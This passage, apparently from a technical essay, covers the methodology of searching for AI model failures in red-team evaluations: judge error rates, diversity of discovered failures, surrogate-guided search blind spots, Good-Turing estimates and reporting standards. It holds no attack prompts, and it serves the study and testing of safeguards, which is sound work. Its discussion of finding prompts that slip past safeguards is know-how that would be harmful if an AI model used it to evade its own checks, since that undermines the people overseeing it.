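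Errors by the automated judge also limit the result. In a sample of 200 replies, the judge agreed with one of the researchers 80% of the time, and 19% of the failures it flagged were false alarms. A single flagged reply among 150 is therefore weak evidence that a prompt is dangerous. Reading only the flagged replies would take far less work than reading every reply, and it would show how many of the hidden failures were real.

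### Counting failures and counting kinds of failure

A search can find more failures but fewer kinds of failure. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on robots and self-driving software. Its method looks for scenarios unlike those already tested, keeps the ones likely to cause failures, and picks a varied batch from these. The table compares it with two simpler versions on a task where driving software has to recognize vehicles. Spread is based on the average distance between failures.

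| Search | Tests that found a failure | Tests that found a severe failure | Spread of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24% | 3% | 0.78 |
| Likely failures only | 32% | 1% | 0.48 |
| Unfamiliar scenarios only | 11% | 2% | 0.91 |

The version that targeted only likely failures found the most, but those failures were more alike and fewer were severe. The percentages for severe failures are too small to rank the three versions with confidence.

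A search can avoid repetition by giving less credit for each further failure of the same kind. If n failures of one kind add ln(1 + n) to the score, 100 failures of a single kind add 4.6, while ten failures of each of ten kinds add 24. *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (2022) studies scores of this type and proves that the hardness result still holds for them.

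Measures of variety can also mislead. If failures fall evenly into k tight groups that are all equally far apart, the average squared distance between failures is proportional to 1 − 1/k. This factor rises from 0.5 with two groups to 0.9 with ten, but only to 0.95 with 20. Huang and colleagues measure both how different the failures' embeddings are and how evenly the failures are spread across topics. One version of their method takes a pattern that caused failures in one topic and applies it to another, so a high topic score could come from a single weakness that affects many topics.

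Grouping failures by what would fix them is slower but more useful to a developer. If one change to a safeguard stops 50 of 60 known failures, those 50 probably share a cause, even if they differ in topic and wording.

No measure of variety among known failures covers regions that the search never tried. If a surrogate wrongly predicts that a region is safe, a search guided by it will avoid that region and never produce the results that would correct the error. Suppose 1% of prompts exploit a weakness in such a region. A search of 500 tests that follows only the surrogate could miss them all. If the tester chooses 100 of those tests at random, the chance of including at least one such prompt is 63%, and with 300 it is 95%.

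Random tests also give a rough estimate of how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered. By a standard statistical estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, the chance that the next random failure is of a new kind is about

kinds seen exactly once / failures found.

If 40 random failures include six kinds that appeared only once, the chance that the next random failure will be of a new kind is about 15%. This calculation would be unreliable for failures from an adaptive search, because the search affects which kinds appear repeatedly.

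### What an evaluation report should include

To interpret a count of failures, a reader needs to know something about how the tester found them. An evaluation report should give at least the budget, the selection rule, the stopping rule, the judge's error rates and the regions left untested.

The budget should count the different prompts, the replies to each, human labels, the queries used to train a surrogate, and any results taken from other models. In Broadwater and Broadwater's study, producing the ranking for Qwen took 28,470 replies, on top of those in the longer test.

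The report should give each prompt's probability of selection, or at least the size of each group and the number of prompts tested from it, so that readers can calculate a weighted failure rate. It should also separate random tests from those the surrogate chose. If a person picked prompts by intuition, there are no probabilities to report, and the failures found that way can't be used in a weighted estimate.

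A tester who decides when to stop based on the results can distort the measured failure rate. Suppose a model fails on 1% of random queries, and each tester stops at the first failure and reports one divided by the number of tests. The average reported rate would be about 4.7%, because a few testers find a failure almost immediately and report very high rates. Fixing the number of tests in advance avoids this, as does using a statistical method designed for early stopping.

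When failures are rare, a judge's false alarms can account for an entire result. The report should therefore give the judge's rates of false alarms and missed failures, preferably for each subject, and the number of replies that people checked.

The report can show what remains untested by listing the number of tests and failures in each category, with an upper limit on the failure rate. It should also name what the pool left out, such as other languages, long conversations or tasks that use software tools, because weighting can't correct for prompts that had no chance of being selected.
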